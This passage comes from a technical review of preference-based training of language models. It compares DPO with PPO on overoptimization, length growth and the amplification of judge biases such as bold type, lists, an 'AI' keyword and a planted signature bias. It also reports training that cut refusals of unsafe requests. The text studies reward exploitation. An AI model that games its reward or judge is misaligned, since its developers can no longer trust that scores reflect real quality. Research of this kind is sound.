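Xu and colleagues also prove that, under ideal optimization, every policy that PPO can reach through a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss on the same data, but some policies that minimize the DPO loss cannot be reached by PPO. DPO's possible solutions therefore include all of the PPO solutions that exploit the reward model. The theorem does not cover how training chooses among possible solutions, so it does not show that DPO is more likely to end up at a bad one.

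Small experiments show that offline training can raise the probability of unlabelled responses, including suboptimal ones. Xu and colleagues trained simple networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and only some of the pairs had labels. DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled, suboptimal response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unlabelled responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network, which chose one of three actions at each step, on a single preference between two sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

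### Why preferred responses can become less probable

DPO can lower its loss while making the preferred response less probable. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses each start with a probability of 10%, and training changes these to 5% and 0.5%. The loss has fallen because the preferred response is now ten times as probable as the rejected one. But 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved from these two responses to others.

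Rafailov and colleagues discuss a statistical explanation for part of the decline in the preferred responses' likelihood. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble its own samples. The average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over samples from the reference policy is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which falls below zero whenever the trained policy $\pi$ moves away from the reference policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that it is more realistic to assume the reference policy resembles the source of both preferred and rejected responses. In that case the average over all responses must fall, but the preferred responses can still become more likely if the rejected ones fall far enough.

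What offline training learns also depends on how similar the two responses are. In each run, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained a model on a single prompt that asked for a one-word answer on whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

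A language model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal state with a vector for that word. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state along the difference between their two vectors. Much of what the words have in common cancels out, and the remaining direction can match "Yes" better than "No". For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred responses lost more probability when the pairs were more similar, and became more probable when the pairs were least similar. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes the decline largely to similar pairs and finds it on both training and test data.

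The decline can undo what the judge was meant to teach. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, a judge model labelled which were refusals, and refusals were preferred. For more than 70% of requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Choosing randomly between responses of the same type gave similar results, so a bias in the reward model does not explain the fall. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the fall.

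Lowering the probability of every answer in the dataset can be useful, because a policy trained on only mediocre answers has to move probability away from all of them to improve. Song and colleagues construct a case in which DPO correctly moves it to a better answer outside the dataset, because the features that separate the labelled answers also identify the better one. Without such shared features, DPO can raise the probability of a worse answer instead.

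### When DPO and reward-based training share an optimum

These results are consistent with the derivation of DPO, which starts from the same objective as PPO. The derivation holds only if the policy can represent any distribution over responses and the implicit reward is right for every response, including those outside the dataset.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine what happens when the policy is less flexible. If it cannot represent the true reward, DPO finds the closest reward it can represent, and pairs that occur more often count for more. Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with only one adjustable number, θ:

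$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{e^\theta + e^{-\theta} + 1}\,\big(e^\theta,\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big)$$

At θ = 0, all three responses are equally probable. Raising θ makes the first response more probable and the second, which is the best, less probable. Suppose nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third. The first is better, so DPO raises θ. With β = 10, θ settles near 0.1, where the probabilities are about 37%, 30% and 33%, and the average reward has dropped from 2 to 1.97. The judge made no systematic errors, and more labels in the same proportions would not help. If all three pairs were equally common, θ would move the other way. A language model has billions of parameters, so the example shows only that the mix of pairs can matter, not how much in practice.

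Song and colleagues address the other requirement by showing that DPO's guarantee depends on global coverage, which means that no policy under consideration makes any response more than $C$ times as probable as the reference policy does. If every policy is allowed, $C$ must be at least as large as the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, that is about $10^{470}$, so the guarantee is useless. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal online policy has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$, or 20 for $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO has no such limit because its loss compares the trained policy with the reference policy only on responses in the dataset. But a policy within the KL limit can still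 make some responses far more probable than the reference policy does, so the online guarantee can also be weak.

A further condition comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. In the optimal policy for the penalized objective, the log ratio of the winner's to the loser's probability is

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

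The optimal policy makes the winner more probable than the loser only if this sum is positive. With a one-point reward difference and β = 0.1, the reward adds 10, enough to overcome a loser that is up to about 22,000 times as probable as the winner under the reference policy. Many pairs exceed that limit. If the winner is 100 words longer and the reference policy gives each extra word a probability of one half, the loser starts about $10^{30}$ times as probable as the winner.

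Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and reward-based training are equivalent only if the sum is positive for every pair. That seems too strong, because the formula holds whatever the sign, and they acknowledge that reward-based training also produces a policy that favours the loser when the sum is negative. Their condition is better understood as a test of whether the shared optimum agrees with the labels. It does identify a weakness of the DPO loss as a measure of progress. If the winner's probability rises from 1% to 3% while the loser's falls from 20% to 10%, the DPO loss treats the pair as correctly ordered, although the policy still generates the loser more often.

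### How well the implicit reward generalizes

How an offline policy treats unlabelled responses depends on how well its implicit reward generalizes. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same preference data, using three language models and three datasets. On new pairs from the same dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

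Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the gap between explicit and implicit reward models to wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens, so training on one phrasing can lower the reward of another phrasing with the same meaning. They trained both kinds of model to prefer four hand-written agreeing answers to four disagreeing ones, then paraphrased the answers. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they almost always preferred the disagreeing answer.

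With ordinary preference data, the gap was smaller and did not always favour the explicit model. These are the average accuracies for six language models trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of chat preferences:

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

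The advantage on mathematics and code differs from the pattern Lin and colleagues found, perhaps because they tested mainly on other chat and summarization data. Training an explicit reward model therefore does not guarantee better judgments on unfamiliar material.

Reliance on wording could make an implicit reward learn some judge biases more readily than others. Bullet markers, bold type and stock phrases involve the same few tokens each time, so the reward might learn to favor them easily. Flattery can take many forms, so a preference for it might transfer less well to new phrasings. This is a conjecture, because the experiments measured how accurately the models ranked responses, not how often a trained policy used these features.

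### Separating exploitation from blind extrapolation

An offline policy exploits a judge when it adopts a feature because the judge's verdicts favoured it. Blind extrapolation is a change in responses on which the judge gave no verdict, and it can happen even if every label is right. Many changes combine the two. For example, a policy may learn from the labels that longer is better and extrapolate to lengths that the judge never saw. The drop in refusals was almost purely extrapolation, because the judge favoured refusals and the policy moved away from them. The drop also shows that offline training can reduce true quality without making the judge's favoured feature more common.

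Song and colleagues tested HyPO, a method that addresses only extrapolation. It trains on the same fixed pairs as DPO but also samples fresh responses from the policy, which it uses only to estimate and penalize the KL divergence from the reference policy. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 69 under DPO to 49 under HyPO, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. A 1.4-billion-parameter model also drifted less and won more often. Because the judge never scores the fresh responses, these gains must come from limiting drift, not from better information about quality. The penalty does not correct bias in the labels, and a policy can still learn that bias while staying close to the reference policy.

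The labels can help distinguish the two causes. Exploitation is a plausible explanation if the judge usually chose the response with a given feature over an otherwise equal one without it, and the feature becomes more common after training. If the feature becomes more common even though it is absent from the dataset, or the judge usually chose the response without it, the judge's preference for it cannot be the direct cause.

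## How badly do DPO and similar methods overoptimize and exploit length?

Offline training can start to make a policy worse before finishing its first pass through the labelled pairs. This is a form of overoptimization: further training fits the labels better while true quality falls. The first systematic measurements date from 2024, and later experiments found the same pattern in newer models. The policy's answers often grow much longer at the same time, but quality can also fall when training controls length.

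### Quality rises and then falls

Rafailov and colleagues trained models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. Each model first learned from written summaries, then trained on about 92,000 preference pairs for one epoch (a single pass through the data), using DPO, IPO or SLiC at one of seven values of β. They measured quality by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, on 256 new posts.

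Win rates rise as the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy grows, then fall as it grows further. Most of the 6.9B policies with low β, which permits more drift, peaked within the first 25% of the epoch, or about 23,000 pairs, then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. Gemma2-2B showed a similar pattern when trained with DPO and SLiC on a dialogue dataset.

The researchers fitted the curves with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for policies trained on a reward model:

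$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and the win rate replaces the gold reward $R$. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. In the original setting, where $R$ is the gain over the starting policy, the gain falls back to zero when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall more than they support this particular formula.

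IPO overoptimized less than DPO and SLiC and drifted less at the same β. Its squared loss penalizes overshooting the target margin, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens. The 1B policies drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

A developer would not have detected the decline from the usual training statistics, because neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was strongly related to the win rate. Detecting it requires sampling responses from the policy and evaluating them.

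In these experiments humans labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so biased labels could explain part of the decline. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same summarization task, but used one reward model both to label the pairs and to score the final summaries. With β = 0.01, the scores of DPO and most of its variants still peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The labels had no bias relative to the scorer, so a likelier cause is that these methods leave responses outside the dataset unconstrained. A score that rises and then falls is therefore not enough to show that a policy exploits its judge.

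Nguyen and colleagues' own method multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, for both responses, and limits extreme values of that ratio. Pairs whose responses the policy has become unlikely to generate lose influence, so training slows by itself. At β = 0.01, this prevented the decline.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes larger open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, also reports diminishing returns from DPO. Training improved performance up to a point that depended on the task, after which further tuning hurt. The developers therefore tried several learning rates and dataset sizes.

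### How a small length gap becomes a large one

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which human raters slightly preferred longer responses. Preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2, while in the dialogue dataset the averages were 79.6 and 75.7. After DPO, Pythia-2.8B produced answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of β gave longer answers.

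The penalized objective can account for much of this growth. Suppose the labels imply $\gamma$ points of reward per token, and response lengths are roughly normal with variance $s^2$. If $\gamma$ is small, winners are about $\gamma s^2$ tokens longer than losers on average. The optimal policy's average length exceeds the reference policy's by $\gamma s^2/\beta$, the formula behind the earlier 250-word example. Combining the two gives

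$$\text{increase in average length} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{average length of winners} - \text{average length of losers}}{\beta}$$

For the summaries, a gap of 2.7 tokens and β = 0.1 imply an increase of 27 tokens, from about 37 to 64. With β = 0.5, the increase is only about 5 tokens. These figures are rough because real lengths have a long tail and training does not reach the exact optimum. Still, a policy's outputs can nearly double in length even if it fits the labels correctly.

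DPO may have a further tendency towards length because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If training raises each token's log ratio by 0.02, a 300-token response gains 6 in total and a 100-token response gains 2. So when the winner is longer, the policy can widen the margin by raising each token's log ratio only slightly. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that, as a result, DPO learns too much from pairs with a longer winner and too little from pairs with a shorter one.

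To test this, they trained Tulu2-13B on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The winner was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 51.0% after training on the first set and 40.6% after training on the second. When they changed the loss to use equal numbers of tokens from both responses, accuracy rose to 49.7% with the second set and barely changed with the first. Unequal token counts thus had a large effect on what the policy learned. However, the test measured accuracy, not response length, so it doesn't show how much of DPO's length growth comes from the sum.

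Summing log-probabilities over tokens is correct in DPO's derivation, since a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. DPO gives less weight to a pair once its margin is large, which partly offsets the advantage of long preferred responses.

### Longer answers without better ones

In Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO almost doubled answer length within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate, again judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. Further training over two epochs increased length and KL divergence but did not improve the win rate. The early gain may also partly reflect length, since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

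The researchers then found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the preference dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the trained policies' own responses. They concluded that DPO learns a length preference that appears mainly outside the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) calls this a structural vulnerability of DPO-like objectives.

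Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression across model sizes and values of β:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \hat\gamma\, n + \text{error}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in a response. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and more under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to move, learns the simplest features first. This does not conflict with the finding that loose budgets give longer answers. The regression measures length's share of everything the policy has learned, and a policy with more room also learns other things.

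Some of this correlation would exist without any preference for length. On a policy's own samples, the average log ratio per token is the KL divergence per token, which is positive. Longer samples have more tokens to sum over, so they tend to get a higher implicit reward. The 30–46% figure therefore probably overstates how strongly the policies favoured length.

DPO also lengthened answers in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), which used MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 human annotators. The average response grew from 289 to 385 tokens for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 310 to 378 for Llama-3.1-8B. The annotators had favoured Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, about as strongly as length, but the share of formatted responses rose only from 58.3% to 61.8% in the smaller model and from 56.0% to 56.7% in the larger one. These increases were within the variation between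 runs. The researchers adjusted the shares for length to exclude formatting that came only from writing more.

A planted bias grew much more. Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to the responses in another dataset and simulated annotators who tended to favour certain names. DPO raised the probability that Qwen2.5-0.5B signed with a typically female name from 50% to 96%. Response quality also rose, as measured by a reward model with the signatures removed.

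A judge's labels can make a policy's answers longer than the responses alone would. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o with DPO on pairs in which the larger model's response was always marked as preferred. The policy trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average.

However, answers do not always get longer. Lu and colleagues found that DPO barely changed the average answer length of Llama3-8B-Instruct, from 421 tokens to 422. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found a slight decrease with the same starting model. That model was already heavily trained for chat and wrote long answers, which may have left less room for growth.

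### Changing the loss to control length

Several methods keep the DPO loss but change the quantity inside its log-sigmoid. In the table, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log ratios of the winner and the loser, and $n_w$ and $n_l$ are their lengths in tokens.

| Method | Quantity inside the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | $\beta(h_w - h_l)$ |
| Length penalty (R-DPO) | $\beta(h_w - h_l) + \alpha(n_w - n_l)$ |
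| Length-normalized DPO | $\beta\,(h_w/n_w - h_l/n_l)$ |
| Token sampling (SamPO) | $\beta(\tilde h_w - \tilde h_l)$, with each $\tilde h$ summed over $\min(n_w, n_l)$ randomly chosen tokens |

Park and colleagues derived the length penalty by subtracting α per token from the reward in the original objective. In the loss, this adds a term equal to α times the winner's extra length. With α = 0.01 and a winner 50 tokens longer than the loser, the term is 0.5, so the loss starts from a 62% chance that the longer response wins. The policy therefore learns less from that pair and more from a pair with a shorter winner. Compared with ordinary DPO runs that produced answers of similar length, the penalized policies won almost 20 percentage points more often on dialogue and almost 15 points more often on summaries.

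Choosing α is difficult. With α = 0.02, Ferrara and colleagues' smaller policy collapsed to 138-token answers. With α = 0.005, the penalty removed 77–89% of the length that DPO had added, but the implicit reward became less accurate on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. The researchers interpret this as a new preference for short answers.

Their own method, BA-DPO, adds a similar term but learns its size from the labels, and it removed about half of the added length. However, when annotators choose longer answers, the labels are the same whether length makes answers better or the annotators are biased, so learning the correction from them can't establish how much length is worth. Ferrara and colleagues prove that shifting the preference for length from one explanation to the other leaves every predicted label unchanged. In their experiments, the correction started at zero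 and the policy started at the reference policy, and training assigned part of the preference to the correction.

Length normalization replaces the sum of a response's per-token log ratios with their average. *Olmo 3* and *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, both use it with β = 5. This β is less strict than it looks, because the effective coefficient on each response's total log ratio is β divided by the response's length, which is 0.1 for 50 tokens and 0.01 for 500. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) also notes that normalization lowers the effective β, and reports that adding it to its own method significantly worsened results on two chat benchmarks.

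Length normalization can even create a length preference that the judge does not have. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to four responses, one good and one bad at 50 tokens and one good and one bad at 100 tokens. The judge gives good responses a reward of 0.1 and bad ones −0.1, whatever their length. Under ordinary DPO with β = 0.1, the optimal policy still writes a long response half the time. With normalization and β = 5, that share rises to 57%. This happens because the same reward changes the total log probability of a long response twice as much as that of a short one, and the good long response gains more probability than the bad one can lose.

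SimPO, Meng and colleagues' method, also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference policy and requires the winner to lead by a fixed margin. Without this averaging, SimPO produced long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark, fell from 32.1% to 19.1% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 30.5% for SimPO without averaging on the same starting model, so the benefit of averaging seems to depend on other details of training.

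Token sampling compares equal numbers of tokens without changing the scale of the reward for pairs of equal length. Its effect on response length has been inconsistent, as the averages below show.

| Starting model and training data | Source | Before training | DPO | Length penalty | Token sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B, UltraFeedback | Lu and colleagues | 262 | 372 | 250 | 339 |
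| Llama3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | Lu and colleagues | 421 | 422 | 377 | 375 |
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue | Lu and colleagues | Not reported | 250 | 246 | 113 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Reddit summaries | Lu and colleagues | Not reported | 54 | 47 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MultiPref | Ferrara and colleagues | 289 | 385 | 311 | 421 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiPref | Ferrara and colleagues | 310 | 378 | 317 | 383 |

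The penalty gave shorter answers than DPO in every case, while sampling gave longer ones in three of the six, although the last difference is within the variation between runs. Shorter answers were not always better. For Tulu2-13B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 15.0% with DPO, 17.6% with sampling and 13.4% with the penalty. Averaging over tokens and rescaling by the pair's mean length gave 283-token answers and a win rate of 14.5%. *AdaDPO* (2026), which balances the updates from the winning and losing answers, produced shorter answers than DPO in 12 of 16 combinations of training settings.

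### Overoptimization after length control

Park and colleagues hoped that controlling length would also keep quality from peaking early, and in their dialogue run it did. The penalized policy's win rate improved throughout two epochs and ended higher than ordinary DPO's, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

The result did not carry over to summarization. Rafailov and colleagues applied the same penalty to the 2.8B Pythia model and still found a hump-shaped curve. The penalty improved length-adjusted win rates, but at low KL divergence the penalized policies won less often than ordinary DPO policies. They concluded that the penalty changes the trade-off between drift and quality but does not fix overoptimization, and may make it worse. Nguyen and colleagues' length-penalized policy also declined at β = 0.01, although the same reward model provided its labels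 and evaluation.

Restricting one feature can also push the policy towards another. In the run where Ferrara and colleagues' length penalty cut answers to 138 tokens, 70% of responses contained Markdown, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. The annotators had favoured both length and Markdown, but the penalty applied only to length.

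## Which regime produces more of the biased feature when both use the same judge?

DPO can amplify length and formatting even though the judge gives no new verdicts during training. Testing whether online training amplifies them more requires training online and offline policies from the same starting point, with the same judge, and counting how often each policy uses the favoured feature. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this test, and their online policies used more of the favoured formatting than their offline policy did. Other experiments found anything from a large gap to none, but most changed something besides the regime.

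### One biased reward model, three training methods

Zhang and colleagues deliberately biased a reward model. They started with preference data free of bold text and lists, then added a few pairs in which the formatted response won (0.7% for bold text and 1.4% for lists). On test pairs identical except for the formatting, the reward model preferred the bold version 83% of the time and the list version 80% of the time, compared with 57.5% and 51% without the added pairs.

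They used this judge to train Llama-3-8B-SFT, a model that rarely uses bold type. One-shot DPO used the starting policy's responses to all 60,000 prompts. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and the latest policy wrote the responses for each round. PPO sampled responses throughout training. The table also shows how much each method multiplied a feature's odds (the share of responses with the feature divided by the share without it).

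| Policy | Responses with bold type | Responses with lists | Odds of bold type, relative to start | Odds of lists, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.37% | 27.0% | 1 | 1 |
| One-shot DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 11.8 | 2.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 99 | 3.4 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 79 | 2.4 |

Both online methods produced far more bold type than one-shot DPO. The differences for lists were smaller, and PPO's lead of 2.1 percentage points is within sampling error because the two test sets had 805 and about 2,000 prompts.

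The starting rates may explain why the two features behaved differently. The judge ranked five responses to each prompt, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. If each response has a 0.37% chance of containing bold type, only 1.8% of these sets include a response with bold type. For lists, 79% of sets include both responses with lists and responses without them. One-shot DPO therefore had many comparisons that could teach it the judge's preference for lists, but few for bold type. Once the policy uses bold type in 4.2% of its responses, 19% of new sets include it, so a second round of sampling provides about ten times as many useful comparisons per prompt. This calculation assumes that responses to the same prompt are independent. Real responses are more alike than that, but the second round should still provide more useful comparisons.

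### Why the gap may not come from fresh responses

After its first round, the iterative policy was about as biased as the one-shot policy, although it had trained on a third as many pairs. That round is itself one-shot DPO on a smaller dataset, so the comparison shows only that tripling the offline data added little bias. It isn't evidence that online training exploits a judge more efficiently. The extra bias came in the second and third rounds, when Zhang and colleagues changed two things at once. They sampled responses from an already biased policy and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy.

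Replacing the reference policy resets the penalty on drift to zero. Suppose the judge adds a fixed bonus $b$ to the reward of any response with the feature. In the optimal policy, the odds of the feature are then

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times e^{b/\beta}$$

One-shot DPO multiplied the odds of bold type by 11.8. If each of three rounds did the same, the odds would rise by a factor of 11.8³, or about 1,640, and 86% of responses would contain bold type. Iterative DPO reached only 26.9%, so the resets alone could account for the gap. In theory, they would have this effect even if the later rounds used responses from the original policy.

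PPO may have produced more bold type because its KL penalty was looser, starting at a tenth of DPO's. In the formula, a coefficient ten times smaller raises the multiplier to the tenth power, which would put bold type in nearly every response. PPO reached only 22.7%, so its bias rate probably depended heavily on how long it trained.

Zhang and colleagues equalized the number of queries to the reward model, but only between the two versions of DPO. They did not compare the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, so the online policies may have used more bold type simply because they had moved further from it.

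The offline responses came from the starting policy, which hardly ever used bold type. Responses from models that use it more often would have given one-shot DPO more evidence of the judge's preference, and the gap might have been smaller.

One can also compare each policy's bias with its gain in win rate. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.2% to 21.4% with one-shot DPO, 28.8% with PPO and 33.1% with iterative DPO. For each point of win rate gained, one-shot DPO added 1.6 percentage points of lists, iterative DPO 1.3 and PPO 1.1. By this measure the offline policy was the most biased towards lists but the least biased towards bold type, adding 0.3 points of bold compared with about 1.2 for each online method. But win rate is a doubtful measure of quality here, because GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 80% of Zhang and colleagues'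 matched pairs and the plain version in only 1%, with ties in the rest.

The judge may affect which online method amplifies a feature more. Zhang and colleagues also tested two existing policies trained from the same starting model with the same code and settings, but with reward models fitted to more preference data. The iterative DPO policy used bold type in 41.5% of responses and lists in 48.7%, while the PPO policy used bold type in only 7.9% but lists in 57.4%. Both used more of each feature than the one-shot policy in the main experiment, but neither has a one-shot counterpart trained with the same judge.

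### A keyword that reached the ceiling under both methods

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found no difference between DPO and PPO in the final bias rate. The starting policy used the word "AI" in 19.4% of test responses, and the responses with the word tended to be better. The policy wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO trained directly on pairs of the best and worst responses, while PPO used a reward model fitted to the same pairs. Both methods raised the share of responses containing "AI" to about 100%.

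When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But it often preferred responses with the keyword because they were better in other ways. In 41.2% of the training pairs, only the winner contained the keyword, while in 0.12% only the loser did. Human raters who chose the best and worst responses for 993 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%.

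Both methods turned this correlation into a preference for the word itself. On new pairs with similar content, the fitted reward model scored the response with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time, and DPO's implicit reward, learned directly from the pairs, did so 74.4% of the time. PPO therefore trained on a biased judge even though the original labeller had no such bias.

Both methods end with the keyword in nearly every response, so the bias rate is too close to its maximum to show whether one is more prone to amplification. A policy that omits the word once in 1,000 responses still has a 61% chance of including it in all 500 test responses. One method may also have reached that level much sooner, but the number of training steps would not be a fair measure of speed because DPO used a learning rate ten times higher than PPO's, half the batch size, and a β of 0.1 rather than 0.001.

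Hahm and colleagues also tested best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N responses and the reward model picks one. The keyword's rate rose from 20% with one response to 60% with 16. Best-of-N does not change the policy, so this increase comes from selection alone, without a feedback loop. The rate also rose with four outside reward models, even though they preferred the keyword-free response when content was similar. When responses with and without the keyword were about equally good, best-of-N did not raise the rate. Like the arithmetic experiments of Soubki and colleagues, these results show that a feature can spread because it accompanies good answers.

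In another experiment, the researchers fitted reward models to the same kind of biased pairs and used PPO to train two ordinary models, in which the keyword did not accompany better answers. At the checkpoints with the highest win rates, the keyword appeared in 21.4% of Qwen3-4B's responses, up from 10.0%, and in 15.0% of Llama-3.2-3B's, up from 11.0%. These rates are well below the ceiling, so a matching DPO run could have revealed a difference between the regimes, but the researchers used only PPO.

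### Response length under PPO and DPO

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, compared response lengths on three preference datasets. The labels came from human raters for WebGPT (general questions), from upvotes for Stack (technical questions), and from automatically generated pairs for RLCD (dialogue). PPO trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on reward models fitted to these data, and an additional experiment used DPO in the same three settings. The average lengths, in tokens, were:

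| Dataset | Before training | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 164 | 230 |
| Stack | 203 | 248 | 257 |
| RLCD | 59 | 68 | 94 |

PPO gave longer answers than DPO in every case. It added about twice as many tokens as DPO on WebGPT and almost four times as many on RLCD. The small gap on Stack is hard to interpret because test responses could not exceed 256 tokens, and both averages are close to that limit. The limit may also have shortened PPO's answers on WebGPT.

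The reward models had a stronger length bias than the labels. Always choosing the longer answer would match only 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, only 2% of PPO's reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

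DPO did not use these reward models, so part of the gap may come from their errors. DPO also learned less from the labels in general. Its implicit reward matched 57% of the WebGPT labels, compared with 62% for the explicit reward model. The figures were 62% and 70% on Stack, and 78% and 80% on RLCD. DPO's shorter answers could partly reflect this weaker fit to the labels, including those that favor better answers.

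The KL coefficient also had a large effect on answer length on WebGPT. When Singhal and colleagues raised PPO's coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, its answers shortened from 230 tokens to 120, below DPO's 164, so the ranking of the two methods on this dataset depended on that setting. On RLCD, the same change had almost no effect on length, and PPO's answers remained longer than DPO's.

Changing the judge could matter more than changing the regime. In another run on Stack, the researchers balanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then trained a new reward model on it. PPO's answers shortened from 257 tokens to 148, which was below their length before training. PPO and DPO differed by only nine tokens on that dataset.

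### Comparisons in which the judge also changed

The longer answers that Guo and colleagues got from online DPO may be due to a different judge. Humans labelled the offline pairs, while the language model PaLM 2-L chose between the online responses. If PaLM 2-L favoured longer answers more than the human raters did, online DPO could produce longer answers even if both regimes amplified their judge's preference equally.

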